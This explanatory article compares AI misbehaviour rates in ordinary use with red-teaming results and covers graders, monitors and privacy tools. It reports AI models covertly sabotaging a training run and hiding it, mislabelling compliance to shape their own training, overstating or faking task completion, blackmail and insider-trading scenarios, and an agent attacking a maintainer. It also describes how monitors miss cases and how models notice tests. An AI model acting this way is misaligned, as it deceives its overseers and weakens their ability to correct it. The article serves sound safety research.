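# How often AI models misbehave in ordinary use, and how that compares with red-teaming results

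## Two ways to measure how often a model misbehaves

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce output that their developers do not want, such as advice that helps someone hurt themselves or a claim to have finished work that is unfinished. Developers estimate how often this happens in two ways: they sample real users' conversations with a released model and count the failures, or they search for inputs that make the model fail and count how often they succeed. The second method usually gives a much higher number, and much of the difference arises because its rate is calculated over inputs chosen to cause failures rather than over ordinary conversations.

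### What counts as a failure

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, tracks twenty categories of output across the company's GPT-5 series. Eleven are disallowed content, meaning output that breaks the developer's content rules, such as harassment, extremist propaganda or unsafe assistance with suicide. Eight are misaligned behavior, meaning conduct contrary to what the developer or user wants. Examples include claiming to have completed a task without doing so, inventing the results of a tool, and "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. The remaining category counts replies in which the model mentions in its written reasoning that it is in an evaluation.

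Disallowed content often starts with a user asking for it, so its frequency depends heavily on who the users are, whereas users rarely ask a model to misreport whether it finished a task. Some disallowed content can also arise without a request. OpenAI's content categories include encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence, which a user can drift into without asking for it.

What counts as disallowed also depends on the product. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of a brainstorming tool for novelists might want to allow material that a children's math tutor should not. Test designers can also misjudge what a policy disallows. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft reviewed ten supposedly harmful political prompts from a published test. They found that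 complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

Misaligned behavior is also hard to identify because an honest mistake and a fabrication can look identical. OpenAI uses models as graders to label whether an output shows a given misbehavior. To help tell mistakes from fabrications, the graders read the tested model's reasoning as well as its reply when they check for misalignment, but they still make errors.

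### Deployment traffic

Deployment traffic, or production traffic, is the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released model. Most of it is mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them.

The volume of ordinary use is also enormous. In mid-2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of the same study. A year later, OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000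 replies would occur about 25,000 times a day.

No published sample covers all of this. Williams and colleagues drew their main sample from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. A rate from such a sample describes only the traffic it covers, and business customers or programmers may see a different rate.

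### Red-teaming and its beginnings

Red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. The searchers may be hired people, outside experts or other AI models.

Users were getting chatbots to misbehave before researchers did so routinely. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after people provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets. Researchers later paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots, and one such project, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, produced about 5,000 conversations. In February 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues) automated the work by having one language model write test questions, a second answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive answers. Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues) described a much larger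 manual effort at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers followed instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and produced 38,961 attacks. Anthropic used data from these attacks to train safer models.

### One formula, two mixes of contexts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can go well one time and badly the next. Each context, meaning the request, the conversation so far, and any tools and files the model has, carries some chance that the model misbehaves in its reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability and estimates it by sampling many replies to one query and taking the fraction that show the misbehavior.

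An overall rate of misbehavior is an average of these chances, weighted by how common each context is:

rate = Σ P(c) × m(c), summed over all contexts c

Here P(c) is context c's share of the mix, and m(c) is the chance of misbehavior in that context. For a given model, P(c) depends on where the contexts came from, but m(c) does not. Williams and colleagues draw turns uniformly from recent conversations, so their P(c) approximates that of real traffic. Red-teamers choose contexts for their high m(c), which produces what Williams and colleagues call a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs".

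Perez and colleagues tested the same chatbot on two sets of questions written by a language model. For the first set, they asked the model only to list questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 3.7% of the chatbot's answers were offensive. They then trained the model to write questions that provoke offensive answers, and the rate rose above 40%. In this second set, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. The 40% therefore mostly measures how the chatbot handled one unusual kind of question. The 3.7% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, since no real users wrote those questions.

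An invented example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose that 99.9% of a model's traffic is ordinary and that the model fails in 0.01% of ordinary turns, a turn being one reply by the model. The other 0.1% comes from people trying to make it fail, and there it fails 20% of the time. In a million turns:

| Context | Turns | Chance of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
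| Hostile | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | about 0.03% | about 300 |

The deployment rate is about 0.03%. A test made only of the hostile prompts gives a rate of 20%, more than 600 times as high, and both rates are correct. Hostile prompts make up 0.1% of traffic but account for two thirds of the failures in deployment.

If hostile users double their share of traffic to 0.2%, the deployment rate rises to about 0.05%, even though the model hasn't changed. If an update instead doubles the failure chance in ordinary turns, the deployment rate rises to about 0.04% because the model is worse. The hostile test gives 20% in both cases, so it would miss the bad update. Someone watching only the deployment rate could mistake a change in the users for a change in the model. The 20% alone is also not enough to calculate the 0.03%, because that requires the share of hostile traffic and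 the failure chance in ordinary turns, which red-teaming doesn't measure.

Not all test sets use extremely hostile prompts. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real user prompts selected because earlier models answered them badly. Selecting prompts this way still raises the measured rate of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that error rates on the company's deliberately difficult mental-health tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

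### Turns, conversations, sessions and users

Even two rates from the same traffic can differ many times over if one counts turns and the other counts people. If each turn fails with chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the example's rate of 0.03% per turn, a ten-turn conversation has a 0.3% chance of containing a failure. The UNU figures work out to roughly 25 messages per user per week, so 0.75% of users would see a failure in a given week, and 32% would see one over a year.

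The independence assumption is usually wrong, and this changes the result. Suppose everyone sends 25 messages a week and all the hostile turns come from one user in a thousand. Nearly all of those users get a failure each week, and most get several. Among everyone else, the weekly chance is only 0.25%. The share of all users who meet a failure is then about 0.35%, less than half of what the simple formula gives, even though the per-turn rate is still 0.03%. Converting a per-turn rate into a per-user rate therefore requires knowing how failures cluster among users.

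OpenAI's figures show this clustering, although they count signs of distress in users' messages, not failures by the model. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If every user sent 25 messages a week and the flagged messages were spread evenly, about 0.25% of users would have shown such signs. For signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, the estimates were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users, compared with 0.75% of users under an even spread. The shares of users are probably lower than an even spread would give partly because heavy users send far more than 25 messages, and presumably partly because some people return to the same trouble again and again.

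For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, the natural unit is often the session, meaning one continuous piece of work. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agentic task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If an agent takes one bad action in a session of 300 steps, its failure rate is 100% by session and 0.33% by step. Williams and colleagues report their ChatGPT figures per 100,000 assistant turns, and the grader labels only the last turn of each sampled conversation.

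Red-teaming results have units too, and they are easier to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals that attackers reach, however many attempts each one takes, rather than the share of attempts that work. They examine a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the original researchers sampled 392 replies to each harmful request and took the most promising one, while for the second they sampled only one reply. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

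The early Anthropic figures need similar care. Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate each whole conversation from 0 to 4 for how successful the attack had been. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so a four-turn conversation included eight replies. If each reply had a 5% chance of being harmful, about a third of conversations would contain at least one harmful reply.

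### What a model can be made to do and what it tends to do

A successful attack proves that a model can misbehave in at least one context, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does so. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", valuable for the examples it finds even when nobody uses them to estimate a rate. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small chance of eliciting harmful output, including queries that the model refuses nearly every time, so a tester who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

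The elicited figure is still the right one for some purposes, such as assessing the risk from attackers. An attacker picks the context that works best and tries again after each refusal. If each try has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is about two in three. An attacker who wants instructions for a dangerous weapon may need only one success, so the average over ordinary use doesn't measure that risk.

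Default behavior is what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to steer it toward misbehavior. The deployment rate doesn't isolate this, because deployment traffic also includes hostile users. In the worked example, two thirds of the failures came from these users. Without their turns, the rate is 0.01%, a third of the deployment rate.

Two models with the same average failure rate of 0.01% can behave very differently. One might fail once in 10,000 ordinary turns whatever the task. The other might be almost flawless unless a software tool breaks in the middle of a job, and then pretend one time in ten that the tool worked. If tools break in one turn out of a thousand, this model also averages 0.01%. A person who uses it for recipes will probably never see a problem, while a programmer with an unreliable server will see problems often. Williams and colleagues remark that unexpected tool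 failures often induce misaligned behavior, with no hostile user involved.

So default behavior is better understood as the pattern of values m(c) takes across all the contexts in which nobody is pushing the model to misbehave. A single rate summarizes that pattern for one mix of users and tasks, and it can go out of date when the mix changes. What counts as pushing is also a matter of judgment. A novelist who wants a convincing villain, a bored teenager testing the limits, and someone with bad intentions may send nearly the same message, and whoever sorts the traffic has to decide which of these messages count as ordinary use.

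## Three views of what the gap means

Researchers broadly agree that models misbehave much more often in tests designed to provoke them than in ordinary use, but they disagree about which result to use when judging a model. Some put most weight on ordinary use and suspect that the most alarming tests largely cause the behavior observed in them. Others rely mostly on the tests, because models have so far had few chances to do serious harm in ordinary use. Developers who measure both rates tend to use them to answer separate questions. These positions overlap, and some of the best arguments for each come from people who don't hold it.

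### The case for ordinary use

The argument for relying on evidence from ordinary use is based on how researchers build red-teaming tests. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with fraud writes a scenario, runs it, and rewrites it if the model doesn't misbehave. The published scenario is therefore usually one that produced misbehavior, while deployment traffic hasn't been selected this way.

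Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) states this position especially forcefully. Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, describes current models as "really nice and somewhat naive". He writes that the known scenarios in which models are dishonest "make it kind of clear that you should be lying".

His main example is a simulation by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. A language model trades shares for a firm under financial pressure. One colleague mentions a coming merger and flags the risk of insider trading, and another tells the model that everyone is counting on it. The model buys the shares and later hides the reason. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that its bosses wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. He also notes that in the same study, the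 rate of the behavior was close to 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and close to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. If he is right, the model has no leaning toward fraud and is only guessing what its employers want. But a model that breaks the law whenever it thinks its bosses would approve is still dangerous at a firm whose bosses are willing to break the law.

Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). The article also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Like Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had expected.

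*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, criticises the tests more methodically. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those experiments seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues worry that researchers do something similar when they put a model in an elaborate fictional scenario and report how it responds.

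One of their examples is a well-known experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. They write that such a result shows that models can produce harmful behavior but "tells us relatively little about their propensity to do so", because nobody knows whether the same thing would happen in a less contrived setting.

They also suggest a control in which researchers tell a model to recommend dessert A, then tell it that dessert B is better, and see whether it wavers between the two. If it does, then a model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may only be reacting to contradictory instructions, even though the story around the shutdown test makes it sound menacing.

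Summerfield and colleagues say they take the risks of scheming seriously, and they ask for controlled experiments and systematic counts. They do not claim that models are safe or that ordinary traffic is better evidence. Their objection to anecdotes also applies to anyone who concludes that models are honest after using them for a few months without trouble.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is also optimistic about current models, but he relies mainly on adversarial tests. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes audits in which one model tries to get another to misbehave, for instance by threatening it with shutdown unless it harms people, and a third model judges the result. Anthropic's scores on these audits improved markedly between May and November 2025. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best metric available, and mentions users' impressions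 only as consistent with them. His optimism depends largely on the audits being informative, so it is not a reason to discount adversarial tests.

### The case for stress tests

People who build high-stakes tests often accept that their scenarios are contrived. Their aim is to map which situations lead to which actions. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* (2025), a forum post defending the blackmail experiments, says, "The point isn't to show what the modal behaviour is!" In the notation of the previous section, the tests estimate m(c), the chance of misbehavior, in contexts whose share of traffic, P(c), is close to zero.

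Those contexts can matter because some failures do far more damage than others. If s(c) is the harm that a failure in context c would cause, then:

expected harm = Σ P(c) × m(c) × s(c), summed over all contexts c

A context can add almost nothing to the overall rate of misbehavior and still account for most of the expected harm.

In a recent example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere placed models in a simulated AI company as research agents with broad permissions. In the version for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a team plans a training run that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In the backstory, Gemini has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights.

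In the run the researchers describe in detail, Gemini found that the training program would load a local file without checking it. It put a file full of zeros there, so training finished normally but removed nothing. It then reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes blocked or altered the work openly.

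Ordinary chat contains nothing like this situation, so a deployment rate measured on chat couldn't show the difference between Gemini and the ten models that hid nothing. Even a sample of agents' work might not show it. If one agent session in 100,000 resembled the scenario, an auditor who read 10,000 sessions would probably see none, but a company that ran a million would have about ten. At Gemini's rate in the test, five or six of those would end in covert sabotage.

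The figure of one in 100,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Lynch and colleagues present their cases as "early warning signs" and say that they are not real incidents. They write that how much a test result should change anyone's view of deployment depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. They also warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the sabotage scenario largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and another model might behave just as badly in a scenario that nobody has found.

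They do cite one real case, in which an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can attack a person in an ordinary dispute that no researcher designed.

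Apollo Research has partly answered the criticism that such tests are contrived. In some of its best-known experiments, it told models to pursue a goal at all costs, which critics saw as an invitation to misbehave. In the talk *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Apollo's Alexander Meinke noted that some scheming also occurred without that instruction. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) found higher rates of scheming in more capable models, though with large differences between tasks. In *Scheming research*, a summary of its assessments, Apollo judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsifies data and pretends to complete tasks, but probably can't cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

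Much of the concern is therefore about later models. Leike says alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he titled his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Someone can accept every published rate of misbehavior in deployment and still worry about what a much more capable model would do when nobody can check its work.

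Both camps think of a language model as playing a role, but they draw different conclusions from this. Summerfield and colleagues infer that a model's behavior in a fictional scenario reveals little beyond that scenario. Defenders of contrived tests infer that researchers should find out what the model's usual character, the helpful assistant, does under pressure. Both inferences are reasonable. However, an actor leaves the role when the play ends, while a model deployed as a company's agent stays in its role for as long as the company uses it, with access to real files and email.

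### The case for using both

Williams and colleagues, whose work at OpenAI supplies many of the published deployment rates, say that safety tests have served "two intertwined goals". One is to see how a model responds in very unlikely situations, and the other is to learn what kinds of misbehavior it shows and how often users will meet them. They consider traditional tests crucial for stress-testing but poor at estimating frequency. To estimate frequency, they propose deployment simulation, which replays real conversation openings with an unreleased model.

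OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" red-teaming and other adversarial tests. One reason is that, in OpenAI's experiments, the method couldn't be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurred once in ten million messages, even though ChatGPT's users would encounter it hundreds of times a day.

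Anthropic had divided the work in a similar way eighteen months earlier. Its paper *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool that groups users' conversations by topic without showing analysts the conversations. The company wrote that tests and red-teaming "rely on knowing what to look for in advance", while patterns in real use can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. In September 2024, for example, the tool helped expose a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so reviewing them one at a time would have missed the network. In that case the users were misbehaving, but the same argument applies to models. Calculator hacking appeared in ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release, without anyone having to think of it first.

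Using both methods is sensible, but people who agree on that can still disagree about what to do when the results conflict. Suppose a model has an excellent record in ordinary use but sabotages a training run in a simulation. To decide whether to release it as a research agent, a developer needs to know how often such a situation will arise and how much damage the sabotage would do. The simulation shows neither, and past use can't show how often the situation will arise once agents have new permissions.

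### What each view predicts

If contrived scenarios produce most of the alarming results, clearer instructions and stories that are less leading should remove most of the misbehavior. The trading simulation fits this prediction. An experiment in which Lynch and colleagues used models as graders partly fits it too. They showed each grader transcripts of a model refusing its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always no. They also told the grader that developers would use transcripts labeled non-compliant to train such behavior out of models.

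Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would discourage the behavior, errors fell to 3.3%. Nothing else changed, so this is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The result is hard to explain by confusion alone. But under the original consequence, a stricter definition of compliance cut errors to about 7%. The model's labels depended on what they would be used for, mostly when the instructions were ambiguous.

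If tests instead reveal dispositions that easy requests never trigger, then models with similar deployment rates should sometimes differ sharply under stress, and real incidents should increasingly resemble the tests as companies give agents more authority. Fixing a model's behavior in one test scenario should also leave related failures in place. Leike reports that after some targeted training, agentic misalignment, the category that includes the blackmail, fell to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Months later, Lynch and colleagues found new failures in newer Claude models, including the mislabeling by Opus 4.8. The stress-testers would expect this, although researchers who keep searching until they find a failure will usually find one.

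Garriga-Alonso expects the opposite trend. If misbehavior in tests comes from misreading what people want, more capable models should understand them better and misbehave less. Apollo's finding that more capable models schemed more is evidence against this, though Anthropic's improving audit scores support it. Neither result isolates the effect of capability, because developers also change their safety training between models.

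If the two rates measure different things, no fixed factor should convert one into the other, and each method should keep finding failures that the other misses. Extremist content is a small example. Figures from Williams and colleagues show that GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test built to be difficult. In real traffic, the rate for the same four models ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns, so the test missed changes that were visible in ordinary use.

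### Where the views part

Six disagreements lie behind these predictions, and evidence bears on all of them.

People disagree about whether anyone can count misbehavior reliably. Commenters on Garriga-Alonso's post argued over a chat in which ChatGPT, according to the user, had invented quotations from a scanned document. The user thought this was close to lying, because the quotations looked designed to please. Others called it a hallucination, meaning an error with no intent behind it. Misbehavior is also hard to count in tests. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns that a single rate of scheming "is not a safe thing to report on its own", because a person can find some errors only by reading the transcripts.

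The size of the gap is also disputed, because it depends on which test and which traffic are compared. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content on 21% of the relevant Challenging Prompts and in 0.063% of turns in real traffic, a ratio of about 330. For extremism, the rate was higher in real traffic than on the test prompts.

A large gap wouldn't matter much if tests still predicted which models misbehave more in ordinary use. A test that exaggerates every model's failure rate a hundredfold is still useful if the models that do worse on it also do worse after release. If the ranking doesn't carry over, training a model to improve its score may not help users.

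Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from around the end of 2025, that tests now provide "much lower signal" for this reason. Apollo itself depends on such tests. If models behave better when they notice a test, the results understate how much they would misbehave in the same situation in real use. A model might also treat an obvious test as a game and behave worse, which would support the critics of contrived scenarios.

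Agents may differ from chatbots, and the strongest complaint about their default behavior comes from real work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes what happened when one researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects. Without being provoked, the models often oversold their results, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and on the hardest tasks cheated without making it clear. The researcher suspects that training rewarded the appearance of success and sees no sign of deliberate sabotage, but would call a human colleague who acted this way "pathologically dishonest". The researcher also acknowledges that this is unusual use and that closely supervised, routine programming probably goes much better. If the account is right, average traffic looks good partly because most of it is easy, and a hard task is enough to bring out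 the problem.

The last disagreement is about whether a lack of disasters shows that a model is safe. People who trust data from ordinary use see a billion conversations without a disaster as strong evidence that it is. People who build stress tests ask how many of those conversations gave the model a chance to cause one. A rate per 100,000 turns doesn't show this, because it includes turns in which the model had no opportunity to do serious harm.

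## Whether misbehavior can be counted reliably in private conversations

Counting misbehavior in ordinary use requires reading conversations that users regard as private. Staff could read only a tiny share of the millions of messages people send each day, and Anthropic notes that the work is repetitive and can be distressing. Developers therefore use AI models for most of the reading. This makes large samples practical and gives users some privacy, but the resulting rates depend on how accurately the models assess what they read.

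### How Clio summarizes conversations

Anthropic's Clio, the tool that helped expose the spam network, organizes raw conversations by topic. It first extracts attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A simple program counts the turns, while a small Claude model identifies the language and describes in a sentence or two what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, locations and other identifying details, which is the first of four privacy layers.

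Clio then converts each description into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the conversations into clusters. As a second privacy layer, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.

Next, a larger Claude model names and describes each cluster. It reads up to 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart. Its instructions again forbid private information (the third layer), and another model check removes any cluster whose description still contains some (the fourth). Finally, Claude groups thousands of clusters under broader headings, with a few dozen at the top. An analyst can start at a heading such as "writing" and work down to a cluster about text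 for search engines. Anthropic estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

To validate Clio, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about subjects such as drug manufacturing and violent extremism, which matter most for counting harm. Anthropic thinks the drop is partly because Claude is evasive about such subjects, which affected both the test chats and Clio's handling of them.

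Anthropic also audited the privacy layers on 5,000 real conversations, using a model given a detailed rubric but no special training data. The audit found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. These results come from one sample and are not a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Anthropic says is difficult to give for free text.

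Clio's full privacy protections apply only when Anthropic studies usage in aggregate. For safety investigations, the company turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a few authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this as a different version of the tool.

The minimum cluster size protects users' privacy by hiding unusual conversations, but it also hides unusual failures. Apart from this rule, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Anthropic says it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio's published results mostly describe what users ask for, so they don't provide a rate at which Claude misbehaves.

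### Classifiers that flagged too much or too little

Clio helped Anthropic find errors in its safety classifiers, which automatically flag conversations for possible rule-breaking. Claude scored 500,000 conversations from late 2024 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Anthropic then compared the average score in each cluster of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to likely classifier mistakes.

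The classifiers flagged too many conversations in which job seekers wanted help with their résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal information. They also flagged too many conversations about security-related programming and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes.

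Because these errors are concentrated in certain topics, the number of flags can change when users' interests change. For example, a busy hiring season could produce more flags even if misuse did not increase.

One weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic treated Claude's concern score as the correct answer. The company compared the scores with human ratings of 200 conversations and found strong agreement. However, it had picked half of those conversations because its safety systems had flagged them, so the check reveals little about harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

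Anthropic's classifiers missed translations that broke the rules, while OpenAI's grader penalized acceptable ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that GPT-5.5's failure rate for hateful content on Challenging Prompts was 13.2%, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

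### Fixed graders and open-ended searches

Williams and colleagues measure the rate of misbehavior with a much less exploratory method than Clio's. They give a GPT-5 model a written definition of each type of misbehavior and have it label randomly sampled replies, using the same instructions throughout. Repeating the procedure on the next model's replies lets them compare the two models.

A fixed grader finds only the kinds of misbehavior that someone has already defined, so Williams and colleagues also run an automated audit to look for new kinds. They assume the audit will catch any new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, any behavior more common than about one turn in 35,000 would almost certainly occur at least ten times. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic.

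That result depends on the assumption that the audit catches everything it sees ten times. The direct evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single, fairly common behavior is limited evidence. An experiment on a different OpenAI system, a monitor that rates the misbehavior of the company's internal coding agents from 0 to 4, gives some reason for doubt. To see how the monitor would handle something unfamiliar, researchers removed each known type of misbehavior from its instructions and had it rate examples of that type again. Of the cases it had previously rated 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of these cases. The company says it is building extra stages to flag unusual low-rated cases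 for them.

The graders also miss some failures because they label only the last reply in a conversation. A model may repeat an annoying habit over many turns, or write code that looks fine until the user runs it.

### Using falling sentiment to find problems

Users' reactions can reveal misbehavior. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. The reasoning models then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and group the problems they find. The conversations come from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

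In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant and wrote code that deleted whole rows without making a backup. The user ran it and came back annoyed because the data was gone. A grader that saw only the code would have had trouble spotting the mistake. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

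Conversations with falling sentiment were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Falling sentiment is therefore useful for deciding which conversations to check, but most violations could still be in the others. If, hypothetically, sentiment fell in 10% of conversations and violations were twice as common there, those conversations would account for only about 18% of all conversations with violations.

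People can also be happy with a bad answer, for example when a model tells them that a weak business plan is brilliant. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems that users hadn't seemed to notice, but the search started from conversations in which something had upset the user. That search can suggest new categories for a fixed grader to count, but it can't measure how often models misbehave.

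Sheahan also found that more capable judges were better at detecting problems and raised fewer false alarms. However, the test set contained a larger share of bad behavior than real traffic does, and a judge that does well on such a set can still do badly when failures are rare.

### Why rare failures are hard to count

Recall is the share of real failures that a grader flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on the traffic as well as the grader, because the grader flags some ordinary replies by mistake.

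Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 replies, and that a grader catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good replies. In a million replies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No misbehavior | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, mark actual misbehavior. Counting every flag as misbehavior would give a rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. If the developer then halved the true rate, the number of flags would fall by only about 4%, which would look like random variation.

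In principle, the developer can correct for these errors. If p is the true rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

so p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate, f, very precisely. If f were really 0.11% and the developer used 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be about 0.021%, twice the true rate.

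A better approach is for people to check the flagged replies. Reading all 1,090 is feasible and would show that only 90 are real misbehavior. Finding the ten misses is much harder. Only about one in every 100,000 unflagged replies is a miss, so checking recall would mean reading an enormous number of harmless private conversations.

Developers estimate a monitor's recall, the share of misbehavior it catches, on examples they have already labeled. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% of serious cases in repeated runs on 21 real transcripts, and 69% in runs on 63 borderline ones. These sets are small and can include only misbehavior that somebody has already found.

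A monitor's precision on a test dataset doesn't always carry over to ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception. On an internal dataset, it had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. On conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning model.

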